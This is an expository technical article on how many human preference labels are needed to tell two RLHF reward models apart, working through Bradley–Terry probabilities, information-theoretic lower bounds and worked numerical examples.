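# How many human preference comparisons it takes to tell two reward models apart

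## What it takes to tell two reward models apart

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score meant to track human preference. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which a language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. People supply the scores indirectly, through preference data. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect this data as a proxy because nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an AI system's answers.

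Preference data usually consists of comparisons, in which a person, called an annotator, judges which of two answers to a prompt is better. The outcome of each comparison is called a label. Collecting labels takes money and attention, so it helps to know how many are needed to find out which of two candidate reward models produced them. The number depends on how much the two models' predictions of annotators' choices differ, and a standard statistical argument converts this difference into a minimum number of labels that any method needs.

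### How comparisons become a reward model

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) illustrates the procedure with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The developers take prompts from an existing collection and sample several answers to each from a pre-trained language model. An annotator ranks the answers. The developers then fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the scoring function that makes the recorded rankings most probable, and use it to tune the language model.

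A ranking of K answers contains K(K-1)/2 comparisons, so four ranked answers yield six labels. InstructGPT's developers split their rankings into pairs this way. Because the six labels come from a single ranking, they carry less information than six separate comparisons would. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for reward models that are linear in known features, fitting the pairs and fitting the whole ranking both converge on the right answer, but fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently. The counts in the theory below are of independent labels, and a dataset may have considerably fewer of these than its advertised number of comparisons.

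Fitting scores to labels requires a rule that turns scores into probabilities. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Write g for the reward gap, the difference between the scores that a reward model gives to two answers. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that an answer wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(-g)),

where g is its reward gap over the other answer and exp is the exponential function. A gap of zero gives even chances, and each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to measure the strength of players, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. They also give a way to picture it. Suppose an annotator perceives each answer's score with a random error added, picks whichever answer then looks better,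 and the errors follow a particular skewed bell curve (the Gumbel distribution). The annotator's choices obey the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

Under this rule, training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward gaps, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Training computes the probability that the current scores give to each recorded label, takes its negative logarithm, and adjusts the scores to lower the average.

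### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions that it says are often violated in practice: preferences are transitive, a single number per answer determines them, only the difference between two answers' numbers matters, and labels are independent across pairs and don't depend on who the annotator is.

The most restrictive part of the model is that it gives each answer a single number. If the first of three answers beats the second at least half the time, and the second beats the third at least half the time, then the first must beat the third at least as often as it beats the second. No set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in Rock–Paper–Scissors. Fang and colleagues note that ten objects form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has to produce all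 45 from nine free numbers. This restriction is also what makes the model attractive, because it lets a reward model predict labels for pairs that no annotator has seen.

Because the formula uses only reward gaps, adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no label probability, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Two reward models that differ only in such constants are not identifiable, meaning that they give the same label probabilities and no number of comparisons can tell them apart. Statisticians usually choose the constants by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero. For counting comparisons, two reward models are therefore different only if they give different reward gaps to at least one pair of answers to the same prompt, and the labels can reveal the difference only if annotators see such a pair.

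### Two candidates, n labels, one verdict

Let A and B be the two candidate reward models, and suppose both are fully known, so the probability of each label under either model can be computed for any pair of answers. One model is chosen at random, with equal probability, and produces n independent labels. A tester looks at the labels and guesses which model produced them. The error, e, is the probability that the guess is wrong. Without any labels, the tester can do no better than e = 1/2.

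In *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) study this problem for arbitrary pairs of distributions. They define its sample complexity as the smallest sample size n at which some test reduces the error to a stated level. This definition doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model and applies to any rule that assigns probabilities to labels, including rules that describe annotators who tire or disagree.

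The minimum comes from a two-point argument, also called Le Cam's method after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. This kind of argument proves that a task needs a lot of data by showing that two possible worlds that call for different answers produce nearly the same data. It starts with the probability that each candidate assigns to every possible sequence of n labels. Because the labels are independent, this probability is the product of n single-label probabilities.

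The best possible test is the likelihood-ratio test. The tester multiplies the probabilities of the observed labels under A, does the same under B, and names the candidate with the larger product. In practice, the tester takes the logarithm of the ratio of each label's probability under A to its probability under B, adds these logarithms, and names A if the total is positive.

The likelihood-ratio test minimises the sum of the two kinds of error. Every test has to assign each possible sequence to one candidate or the other. If it assigns a sequence to A, it errs whenever B produces that sequence, and vice versa. Each sequence therefore adds one of two probabilities to the sum, and the likelihood-ratio test always adds the smaller. *Le Cam's Method* (Kandasamy, Jia and Yang, 2024) gives this argument as a proof.

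The smaller probabilities, added over all sequences, measure the overlap of the two distributions. The overlap equals one minus the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Half of the overlap is the average error of the best test, an identity that lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University state in general form:

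smallest possible e = (1 - TV)/2.

So a tester who wants an error of at most e needs enough labels to raise the total variation distance to at least 1 - 2e. For an error of 5%, the distance must be at least 0.9.

### Why the argument goes through KL divergence

The question now has an exact answer, but it is hard to compute. Calculating total variation distance from its definition requires summing over every possible sequence of labels, and a hundred labels have about 10^30 sequences. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) gives this exponential growth as the reason direct computation is intractable for products of many distributions. The sum is short when all n labels compare the same pair of answers, because only the number of wins matters, but real datasets mix thousands of pairs. Multiplying the distance for a single label by n doesn't work either, because the distance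 never exceeds 1.

KL divergence does add up. Written D, it is the average log-likelihood ratio that one label gives in favour of the true reward model over the other, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the first answer wins with probability p under the true reward model and with probability r under the other, then

D = p ln(p/r) + (1-p) ln((1-p)/(1-r)).

D is zero when p and r are equal and positive otherwise. Each label moves the running total in the likelihood-ratio test towards the correct decision by D on average. Logarithms turn products into sums, so n independent labels with the same D have a total divergence of nD. If D varies between comparisons, the total is the sum of their separate divergences, and a comparison for which A and B predict the same label probabilities adds nothing.

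*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies the two-point argument to preference labels and shows that, even when each comparison is chosen based on earlier labels, the divergence of the whole record is still the sum of each label's expected divergence given what came before. A tester can learn more per label by picking comparisons with a large D, but cannot get more from a label than the best available comparison offers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion for annotators whose attention varies, finding that total information limits what one can learn about rewards and that the number of labels is a poor measure of that information.

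D changes if A and B swap roles, but total variation distance does not. A lower bound derived from D therefore holds with A and B in either order, and the order with the smaller D gives the stronger bound.

### Two inequalities and two bounds

The last step is to show that a small nD implies a small total variation distance. This follows from two inequalities, which Canonne (2022) proves and compares in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*.

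Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(nD/2). To see where it comes from, take any event, such as "the first answer won more than sixty times", and let its probabilities under A and B be a and b. Reducing the data to whether the event happened cannot increase the KL divergence, and for a yes-or-no outcome the divergence is at least 2(a-b)². This holds for every event, including the one with the largest difference, so 2TV² ≤ nD. Setting TV to the required 1 - 2e gives the first bound:

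n ≥ 2(1-2e)²/D.

The other inequality, due to Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber, is easiest to derive using a third measure of difference, the Hellinger distance h. Its square, h², is one minus the sum, over all outcomes, of the geometric mean of each outcome's probabilities under the two distributions. The distance h ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For independent labels, the sums of geometric means multiply, so the sum for n labels is (1-h²)^n, where h² is the squared distance for a single label.

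Now take the smaller of the two probabilities of each sequence and add these up, which gives 1 - TV. The larger ones add up to 1 + TV. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes the product of the two sums at least the square of the sum of geometric means, and Jensen's inequality makes that square at least exp(-nD). Hence TV ≤ √(1 - exp(-nD)). A slightly weaker form, TV ≤ 1 - ½exp(-nD), is more convenient, and with TV = 1 - 2e it gives the second bound:

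n ≥ ln(1/(4e))/D.

Gaikwad's version of the result, that the error is at least ¼exp(-nD), is the same bound solved for e.

Both bounds are inversely proportional to D, so halving the information in each label doubles the minimum number of labels. They differ in how they change as the allowed error e shrinks. The first never exceeds 2/D, however small e is, because Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the total divergence passes 2. As Canonne points out, it then allows a total variation distance above 1, which is impossible anyway. The second bound keeps growing, by about 2.3/D for every tenfold cut in e, but it is uninformative when e is a quarter or more. The bounds cross close to an error of 5%, where both are about 1.6/D. Pinsker gives the higher minimum at 10% (1.28/D against 0.92/D), and Bretagnolle–Huber gives the higher one at 1% (3.22/D against 1.92/D).

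Neither bound is the tightest known. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor ½ in the weaker form to about 0.69, which raises the second bound by roughly 0.33/D at any error level. This gain rarely matters when D is uncertain.

The Hellinger distance gives an upper bound on the number of labels needed. Because the smaller of two numbers is never more than their geometric mean, the likelihood-ratio test has an error of at most ½(1-h²)^n after n labels, so ln(1/(2e))/h² labels are always enough. When A and B predict nearly the same labels, D is close to 4h², and the upper bound is between four and six times the larger of the two minimums for any error of five per cent or less. Pensia and colleagues report the corresponding general result that, with equal prior odds and under mild conditions, the sample complexity is ln(1/e)/h² up to constant factors. They also show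 that this formula can fail when one candidate is much more plausible than the other at the outset, in which case far fewer data may be enough.

### Why the bound also binds a learner

Training a reward model starts from labels and searches an enormous space of scoring functions, rather than choosing between two finished candidates. A result about two known candidates may therefore seem not to apply to training.

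Both lower bounds on n also apply to learning a reward model, because any good learner can be turned into a test. Suppose a learning method takes n labels and, with error probability at most e, outputs a reward model within distance t of the true one, whichever reward model is true. If A and B are more than 2t apart, the output cannot be within t of both. We can therefore test between them by running the method on n labels from one of them and naming the candidate within t of the output. The test is correct whenever the output is within t of the true model, so its error is at most e and n has to satisfy both bounds. *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) uses the same conversion for a different estimation problem. The distance measure has to treat indistinguishable models as the same model. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) builds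 this into its definition of error, and for reward models it means ignoring any constant added to all the rewards for a given prompt.

The learner's task is at least as hard as the tester's, because knowing the candidates in advance can only help. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) give the general principle that the worst-case loss over all possibilities is at least the worst-case loss over any subset of them. The smallest useful subset has two members.

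The argument shows that no method can do well on both candidates from too few labels. It doesn't limit a method that only has to do well on one. A method that always outputs A needs no data if A is true, and a bound that rests on the pair A and B doesn't apply to a developer who has independent grounds for ruling B out.

The bound's strength also depends on the choice of pair. If A and B are far apart, a few labels separate them and the bound is trivially low. If they are closer than the tolerance, a learner may confuse them and still meet its guarantee. The useful pairs lie just beyond the tolerance and have the smallest D. Lecture notes from Stanford describe finding these pairs as the method's key difficulty, and add that it works better when the unknown quantity has few dimensions. For reward models with many adjustable features, a related technique called Fano's method compares many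 candidates at once.

A learner can have more than the minimum number of labels and still use them badly. It can't rely on the likelihood-ratio test, which requires both candidate reward models to be specified in advance, because it doesn't have those candidates. Zhu and colleagues fit a reward model by maximum likelihood and then always choose the answer it scores highest. For some problems, the expected loss of this policy is at least 0.1 at every sample size above one. Under the same assumptions about the data, a more cautious method that marks down answers the data represent poorly has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

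## One pair of answers on which the two models disagree

The simplest case has one prompt and two answers. Reward model A scores the first answer higher by g, and reward model B scores the second higher by the same amount. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with A's scores, they prefer the first answer with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(-g)). If they follow it with B's scores, that probability is 1-p.

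Putting these probabilities into the formula for the KL divergence gives

D = p ln(p/(1-p)) + (1-p) ln((1-p)/p) = (2p-1) ln(p/(1-p)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds, ln(p/(1-p)), are just g. The other factor, 2p-1, equals tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from -1 to 1. So

D = g tanh(g/2).

Each label raises the running total in the likelihood-ratio test by g if the first answer wins and lowers it by g if that answer loses. The factor tanh(g/2) is the probability that a label moves the total in the correct direction minus the probability that it moves it in the wrong one. This equals 2m, where the margin m is how far the probability of a label is from one half.

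For small gaps, tanh(g/2) is close to g/2, so D is close to g²/2, and D never exceeds g²/2 at any gap. Halving a small gap halves both the weight of each label and the surplus of correct labels, which leaves a quarter of the information. Pinsker's bound then becomes n ≥ 4(1-2e)²/g². *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* derives the same inverse-square law for deciding which of two answers has the higher reward, with g multiplied by a factor for the annotator's attention. The law fails for large gaps, because tanh(g/2) levels off and D grows only in proportion to g. Above a gap of 2.94, a single label is right more than 95% of the time.

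### A gap of 0.2

When g = 0.2, the first answer wins 54.98% of the time under A and 45.02% under B, so D = 0.2 × tanh(0.1) = 0.0199 nats. For an error of 5%, Pinsker's bound is at least 82 labels (2 × 0.9²/0.0199), and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is at least 81 (ln(5)/0.0199).

The true minimum is easy to find here. All labels carry the same weight, so the likelihood-ratio test names A if the first answer wins more often than it loses. The best possible test is therefore a majority vote. If A is true, the number of wins has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1-p)), and the vote goes wrong when the wins fall below n/2. For an error of 5%, n/2 has to lie 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so

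n = 1.645² p(1-p)/m²,

which is about 270. The exact binomial calculation gives 271. For other small gaps the number is roughly 10.8/g², or about 1,080 labels at a gap of 0.1 and 27,000 at a gap of 0.02.

The 271 labels can come from 271 people comparing the same two answers or, equally well, from 271 different pairs, as long as A and B give each pair a gap of 0.2 in opposite directions. The tester then counts how many labels agree with A. Testers need 271 labels if they fix n in advance, but fewer on average if they stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

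Stricter error levels separate the two bounds:

| Allowed error | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82 | 81 | 271 |
| 1% | 97 | 162 | about 540 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 277 | about 950 |
| one in a million | 101 | 624 | about 2,260 |

Pinsker's bound stops rising at 101 labels. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound continues to rise with the true number, but it remains too low by a factor of three to four.

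### Where the missing factor comes from

Suppose B is true, so the first answer wins 45% of the time on average. For the majority vote to go wrong, the first answer's share of wins in the labels only has to reach 50%, which is halfway to the 55% that would be typical if A were true.

In a long run of labels, the probability of seeing an untypical share of wins shrinks like exp(-n × d), where d is the KL divergence of the observed share from the expected one. For a share of 55%, d is D, or 0.0199. For a share of 50%, it is

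ln cosh(g/2) = 0.00499,

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. Divergence grows with the square of the distance, so going half as far takes about a quarter as much. The same factor of four links D to the squared Hellinger distance, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) proves the general fact behind it: as two distributions approach each other, the ratio between any two measures from a broad family tends to a constant.

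Statisticians call ln cosh(g/2) the error exponent of this problem, or its Chernoff information. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) gives the formula that Herman Chernoff established in 1952, in which the error is close to

(K/√n) exp(-n × Chernoff information),

where K depends on the problem but not on n. For a gap of 0.2, K is about 4. The square root makes a real difference at these sample sizes. The exponential factor alone would take 1,384 labels to fall to 0.1%, but at n = 950 the factor K/√n is already down to about 0.13. This is also why the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is too low by a factor of 3.3 at 5% and approaches a factor of four only at very small errors.

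Half of the loss comes from the Jensen step in that bound's proof, where an expression in D replaces the sum of geometric means. For this pair the sum is exactly 1/cosh(g/2) per label, so the step can be skipped, which doubles the bound to 162 labels at 5% and 554 at 0.1%. The rest of the loss comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which bounds the error in terms of the square of that sum, while the actual error shrinks roughly like the sum itself.

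### The sample complexity up to constants

Few pairs of distributions allow such an exact calculation. For other pairs with equal prior odds, Pensia and colleagues give the formula ln(1/e)/h² for e up to 1/8 and h² up to 0.125. For the opposite-verdict pair, h² = 1 - 1/cosh(g/2), which stays within that limit for gaps up to about 1.06.

At a gap of 0.2, h² is 0.00498. The formula gives 602 labels for an error of 5% and 1,387 for 0.1%, and the true numbers are 0.45 and 0.69 times these values. Because the formula overestimates the number of labels needed, it is safe to use for planning here.

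The equal-odds formula dates from 2002. Pensia and colleagues added an answer for unequal odds, which is the usual situation when a developer already has a reward model and some reason to trust it.

### When one candidate is improbable beforehand

Suppose a developer uses reward model A and assigns a prior probability w of 2% to the rival model B describing the annotators. If the developer chooses A without looking at any labels, the probability of error is 2%, so a developer who can accept that error needs no comparisons. Suppose instead that the developer wants an error probability of 0.1%.

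The likelihood-ratio test is still the best test, but its threshold changes. It now selects B only if the likelihood ratio in favour of B is more than (1-w)/w, which is 49. At a gap of 0.2, each label changes the ratio by a factor of 1.22, so B has to lead by at least 20 labels. About 680 labels then bring the average error down to 0.1%, compared with 950 at equal odds.

Pensia and colleagues found that the general formula depends on how e compares with w:

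- If e lies between w/100 and w/4, as it does here, the number is proportional to w ln(1/w)/I. I is the mutual information, meaning the average amount by which one label reduces uncertainty about which model is true.
- If e lies between w² and w/100, the number is proportional to ln(w/e) times the number for an easier problem with less lopsided odds. A tester can reach it by splitting the labels into batches, testing each batch and taking the majority verdict.
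- If e is at most w², which is 0.04% here, the number is again proportional to ln(1/e)/h², and the prior affects only the constant.

The first formula compares the uncertainty the developer must remove with the amount one label can remove. The developer starts with 0.098 nats of uncertainty about which model is true, and at most 0.008 nats can remain if the error is to be 0.1%. One label removes at most 0.00039 nats on average, so the developer needs at least 231 labels. This lower bound follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result relating error to remaining uncertainty. The harder part of the proof was showing that a constant multiple of this number is always enough.

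Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, later replaced the three cases with one formula. It holds for any prior w up to one half and any error up to w/16. Define

λ = ln((1-w)/e) / [ln(w/e) + ln((1-w)/e)],

and let S be the sum, over the possible outcomes of a label, of (probability under B)^λ × (probability under A)^(1-λ). The sample complexity then lies between one half and twice

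λ ln(w/e) / ln(1/S),

rounded up to whole labels. With equal odds, λ is one half and S is 1 - h², the same sum of geometric means as before. In the developer's case λ is 0.70, and the formula puts the number between 248 and 991, a range that contains the actual 680. For equal odds and the same error of 0.1%, the range is 312 to 1,245. A fourfold range is wide for a budget, but it comes with explicit constants, which the earlier result did not provide.

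Which candidate is the improbable one can matter a lot, although it makes no difference for the opposite-verdict pair. Pensia and colleagues give an example in which one candidate predicts that an outcome never happens and the other predicts that it sometimes does. The equivalent for preferences is a pair in which the first reward model predicts that annotators never choose a particular answer (the limit of a very large reward gap) and the second predicts that 5% of them do. With w still at 2% and e at 0.1%, 59 labels are enough if the second model is the improbable one, because a single choice of that answer proves it right. If the first model is the improbable one, the developer needs 135 labels, because only a long run without that choice can outweigh the model's low prior probability.

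### Separate limits for the two errors

The drawback of using 680 labels instead of 950 is that the test wrongly keeps A in about 3% of the cases in which B is true. It wrongly switches to B in about 0.04% of the cases in which A is true. The average error is 0.1% only because the developer expects B to be true so rarely. If the developer's confidence in A is misplaced, the 3% is the relevant figure.

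A developer who doesn't want to rely on a prior can limit each error separately. Suppose the chance of missing B when it is true can be at most 5%, and the chance of discarding A when it is true at most 0.1%. At a gap of 0.2, this takes about 560 labels. *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito, 2026) derives lower bounds for unequal limits like these, using Rényi divergence, a family of measures that has KL divergence as a limiting case. Its bound here is 290 labels, about half the number needed.

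Unequal limits also change the error exponent. If one limit stays fixed while the other shrinks, the exponent for the shrinking error is D, by a classical result called the Chernoff–Stein lemma. At a gap of 0.2, each further tenfold cut in that error eventually takes about 116 more labels, compared with about 461 when both errors have to shrink together. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound therefore has the right rate for a developer who is strict about only one kind of mistake, but only a quarter of the right rate for one who is equally strict about both.

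### Labels that come from neither candidate

All these numbers are for the case where either A or B describes the annotators exactly. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, relax this condition by letting an adversary corrupt a small share of the data. They show that the sample complexity stays the same up to constant factors if the corrupted share is below roughly h².

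At a gap of 0.2, that is about half a percent of the labels. At worst, the adversary uses them to push the winning probability towards one half, which cuts the margin from 5.0 to 4.5 percentage points. The majority vote then needs about 335 labels instead of 271 for an error of 5%. With 5% of the labels, the adversary can erase the margin, making A and B impossible to tell apart.

With two possible outcomes, the required number rises smoothly between these extremes. With three, such as a win, a loss and a tie, a small difference in corruption can have a much larger effect. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct one example in which a relatively tiny increase in corruption multiplies the required sample size. In another, a test designed for slightly less corruption than there is fails no matter how much data it receives.

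## Two models that rank answers alike but differ in strength

Suppose reward models A and B both score the first answer higher than the second, A by 1 and B by 2. A noise-free annotator, who always picks the answer with the higher score, picks the first answer whichever model is true. Each label has probability 1 under both models, so D is zero and this annotator's labels cannot separate them. The tester's error is still one half after a million repetitions. If the models ranked the answers in opposite orders, one label from this annotator would be enough to tell them apart.

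An annotator who always picks the higher-scored answer reveals only the order of the answers. The size of a reward gap affects the labels only if annotators sometimes pick the lower-scored answer.

### How noise reveals the size of a gap

Let β be the annotator's precision, which multiplies the reward gap in the formula for the choice probability. The first answer wins with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(-β)) under A, where the gap is 1, and r = 1/(1 + exp(-2β)) under B, where the gap is 2. The tester has to know β, because a gap of 1 at precision 2 gives the same label probabilities as a gap of 2 at precision 1.

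The log-odds of a win are β under A and 2β under B. A loss for the first answer therefore favours A by β more than a win does, and the formula for D simplifies to

D = β(1-p) - ln(r/p)

when A is true. The last column below gives the number of labels that the likelihood-ratio test needs for an error of 5%.

| Precision β | Wins under A | Wins under B | D (nats) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
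| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 0.028 | about 200 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 0.083 | about 70 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 0.130 | 57 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 0.096 | 87 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.9994% | 0.012 | 955 |

D is largest at a precision just below 2. At low precision, both win rates are close to one half, and noise hides the gap. At high precision, both are close to 1, and the annotator errs too rarely to show how large the gap is. At precision 6, the first answer loses about once in 400 comparisons under A and once in 160,000 under B. The best test then chooses A if the first answer loses even once, and most of the 955 labels are needed because that loss is rare even under A.

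*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* explains the peak with a formula. The Fisher information of one label, which measures how sharply the label's probability responds to a small change in the gap, is β²p(1-p). When two gaps are nearly equal, D is about half the Fisher information times the squared difference between the gaps. As precision grows, β² rises, but p(1-p) shrinks exponentially once the better answer nearly always wins. For a gap of g, the Fisher information is largest when βg is about 2.4, which is a win rate of 92%.

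The same effect appears in recommender systems. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies how to recover a table of hidden ratings from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. If each vote exactly follows the sign of the hidden rating, very different tables can produce the same votes, even when the overall scale is known. Adding random noise to the ratings before taking their signs makes recovery possible, provided the table has a simple enough structure. As long as Gaussian noise is smaller than the largest rating, the paper's recovery guarantee improves as the noise grows.

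### Why large gaps are expensive to measure

At high precision, both 1-p and ln(r/p) are close to exp(-β), so D is close to (β-1)exp(-β). Larger gaps reduce D, as higher precision does. If the precision is fixed at 1 and A gives a gap of g while B gives a gap of g+1, D is close to exp(-(g+1)) for large g, so it falls exponentially as g grows.

Telling the models apart with an error of 5% takes at least 25 labels for gaps of 1 and 2, 917 for gaps of 5 and 6, and about 135,000 for gaps of 10 and 11. These minimums come from Pinsker's bound, using the order of A and B with the smaller D. Adding 1 to both gaps multiplies the minimum by about 2.7, although the gaps still differ by 1.

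A closely related factor appears in guarantees for online RLHF, in which developers collect new labels on the current language model's answers during training. Until recently, the number of labels in these guarantees grew exponentially with R, the width of the range of possible rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this growth to converting win rates into rewards. The error in the reward gap is roughly the error in the estimated win rate p divided by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is p(1-p) at precision 1. At a gap of 10, this magnifies a small error about 22,000 times. Gaps this large are realistic for questions with a single correct answer, which annotators choose almost every time.

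Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by changing which answers annotators compare. In each round of their method, SE-POPO, one answer comes from the language model in training and the other from a fixed partner model. The model is trained for a high win rate against the partner instead of a high estimated reward, and it then becomes the partner for the next round.

The proof relies on the partner's answers improving. If an answer's reward is at most 1 above its partner's, its shortfall from the best possible reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. A poor first partner doesn't meet this condition, but a model that clearly beats it must have gained at least a constant amount of reward, so about R rounds are enough. The total number of labels is proportional to R⁷, assuming that win rates are linear in known features. R⁷ exceeds exp(R) for every whole number from 2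 to 21, so the result describes growth at very large ranges and doesn't guarantee a small label budget at moderate ones. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that also optimises preferences instead of rewards to avoid the exponential factor.

An example from Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, shows why the choice of the second answer in each comparison matters. There is one poor answer with a reward of 0 and two good ones whose rewards differ by 2, and the starting model nearly always gives the poor one. Li and Yan proved that a method that always draws the second answer from this starting model can remain short of the best policy for exponentially many rounds.

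Suppose reward model A gives the two good answers scores of 10 and 8, and reward model B gives them 8 and 10. For an error of 5%, the tester needs more than 8,000 labels if annotators of precision 1 compare the first good answer with the poor one, but only three if they compare the two good answers with each other.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in an experiment that used a reward model instead of human annotators. After two rounds of training, models trained with a current partner and with the original partner beat the starting model almost equally often (86.95% and 86.83%). Their average rewards were further apart, at -3.35 and -4.09.

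SE-POPO finds good answers without measuring how much better they are than bad ones, so it doesn't make the gap between a fixed pair of answers easier to measure. If the only available comparison has a reward gap of either 10 or 11, telling which it is still takes at least about 135,000 labels.

### Irrational choices that reveal more than rational ones

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how well a program can infer a person's rewards from irrational behaviour. They used simulated people because experimenters can't assign real people a particular irrationality or check an inferred reward against the true one. A rational simulated person chose the actions with the highest expected total reward. The researchers then changed one part of this calculation at a time to produce random noise in choices, optimism, an illusion of control, short-sightedness and other kinds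 of irrationality.

The experiments used small randomly generated decision problems, a grid with holes to avoid, and a simulated car merging into traffic. In the random problems, the program was given the exact type and degree of irrationality and had to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates. Every type of irrationality except one based on prospect theory, which distorts gains and losses, had at least one setting that led to better inference than rational behaviour did. With 30 observed actions, optimism worked best, followed by the illusion of control and choice noise.

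The driving results show why this happens. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four candidate reward functions, so their behaviour gave only 0.004 nats of information, out of a possible 1.39, about which one was true. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged normally otherwise, so their behaviour gave 0.70 nats.

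Chan and colleagues also proved the result for a case almost identical to the gap-1, gap-2 pair, in which one action has an unknown positive reward and the other has a reward of zero. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever its reward, but a person with choice noise takes it with a probability that is different for each reward, so this probability identifies the reward completely. However, the proof is about the information in the exact choice probabilities, which have to be estimated from labels. At precision 6, that takes a great many labels.

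All these gains depend on modelling the irrationality correctly. When the program modelled people with other biases as simply noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming simple noise. Annotators' mistakes can therefore mislead a tester who doesn't know how they arise.

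### When noise-free preferences are more informative

Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*. Their learner sees n pairs of samples from an unknown distribution, each labelled to show which sample is more probable under that distribution. With noise-free labels, the learner's error can shrink in proportion to 1/n. With samples alone, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and noisy labels improve the constant but not the rate. They also proved a matching lower bound for noise-free labels.

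For a bell curve with an unknown centre, the more probable of two samples is the one closer to the centre. Each noise-free label therefore shows which side of the pair's midpoint the centre is on. Many midpoints fall near the centre, so the range of possible centres shrinks quickly.

The proof assumes that, for any two candidate distributions, there is a positive probability of drawing a pair of samples that they order differently. The gap-1 and gap-2 models violate this assumption because they order their only pair the same way. Jourdan and colleagues discuss such failures. Under an exponential distribution, for example, smaller values are more probable whatever its unknown parameter is, so noise-free preferences provide no information about that parameter.

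A noise-free annotator can still tell apart two models that differ in strength if that difference makes them rank some other pair of answers differently. Suppose that correctness adds 1 to an answer's score under A and 2 under B, while polished style adds 1.5 under both. The models rank any pair that differs only in correctness the same way. But A scores a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one, and B does the reverse, so a single noise-free label on that pair tells them apart.

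### When the difference in strength matters

Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether an improvement on one prompt matters more than an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that, for this reason, no algorithm can always find the best language model from ordinal comparisons alone. Their proof uses two language models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Two developers who agree on the better answer to each prompt supply identical data, even if they disagree about which prompt matters more. Any algorithm therefore picks the same language model for both developers, and it is the wrong choice for one of them.

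Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 test comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on labels without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start.

In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can infer how much better one answer is than another from how often annotators choose each. Whitfill and Slocum object that annotators would almost always reject both an answer with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice, although the second flaw matters far more. Real datasets also tend to have only one label per pair, which is too few to estimate how often annotators would choose each answer.

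They instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected these judgments for more than 25,000 pairs. Each comparison took about 6–10% longer. In a small test, annotators also judged which of two language models they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts selected the preferred language model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on ordinary labels. The payments were hypothetical, and the two language models differed on only three prompts, so the test shows that the amounts contain useful information about the strength of preferences, but it doesn't show how well the method works at full scale.

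If B's gaps are twice A's on every prompt, none of these trade-offs changes. Whitfill and Slocum show that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change how language models rank by average reward. Strength can affect this ranking when the ratio of B's gaps to A's varies between prompts.

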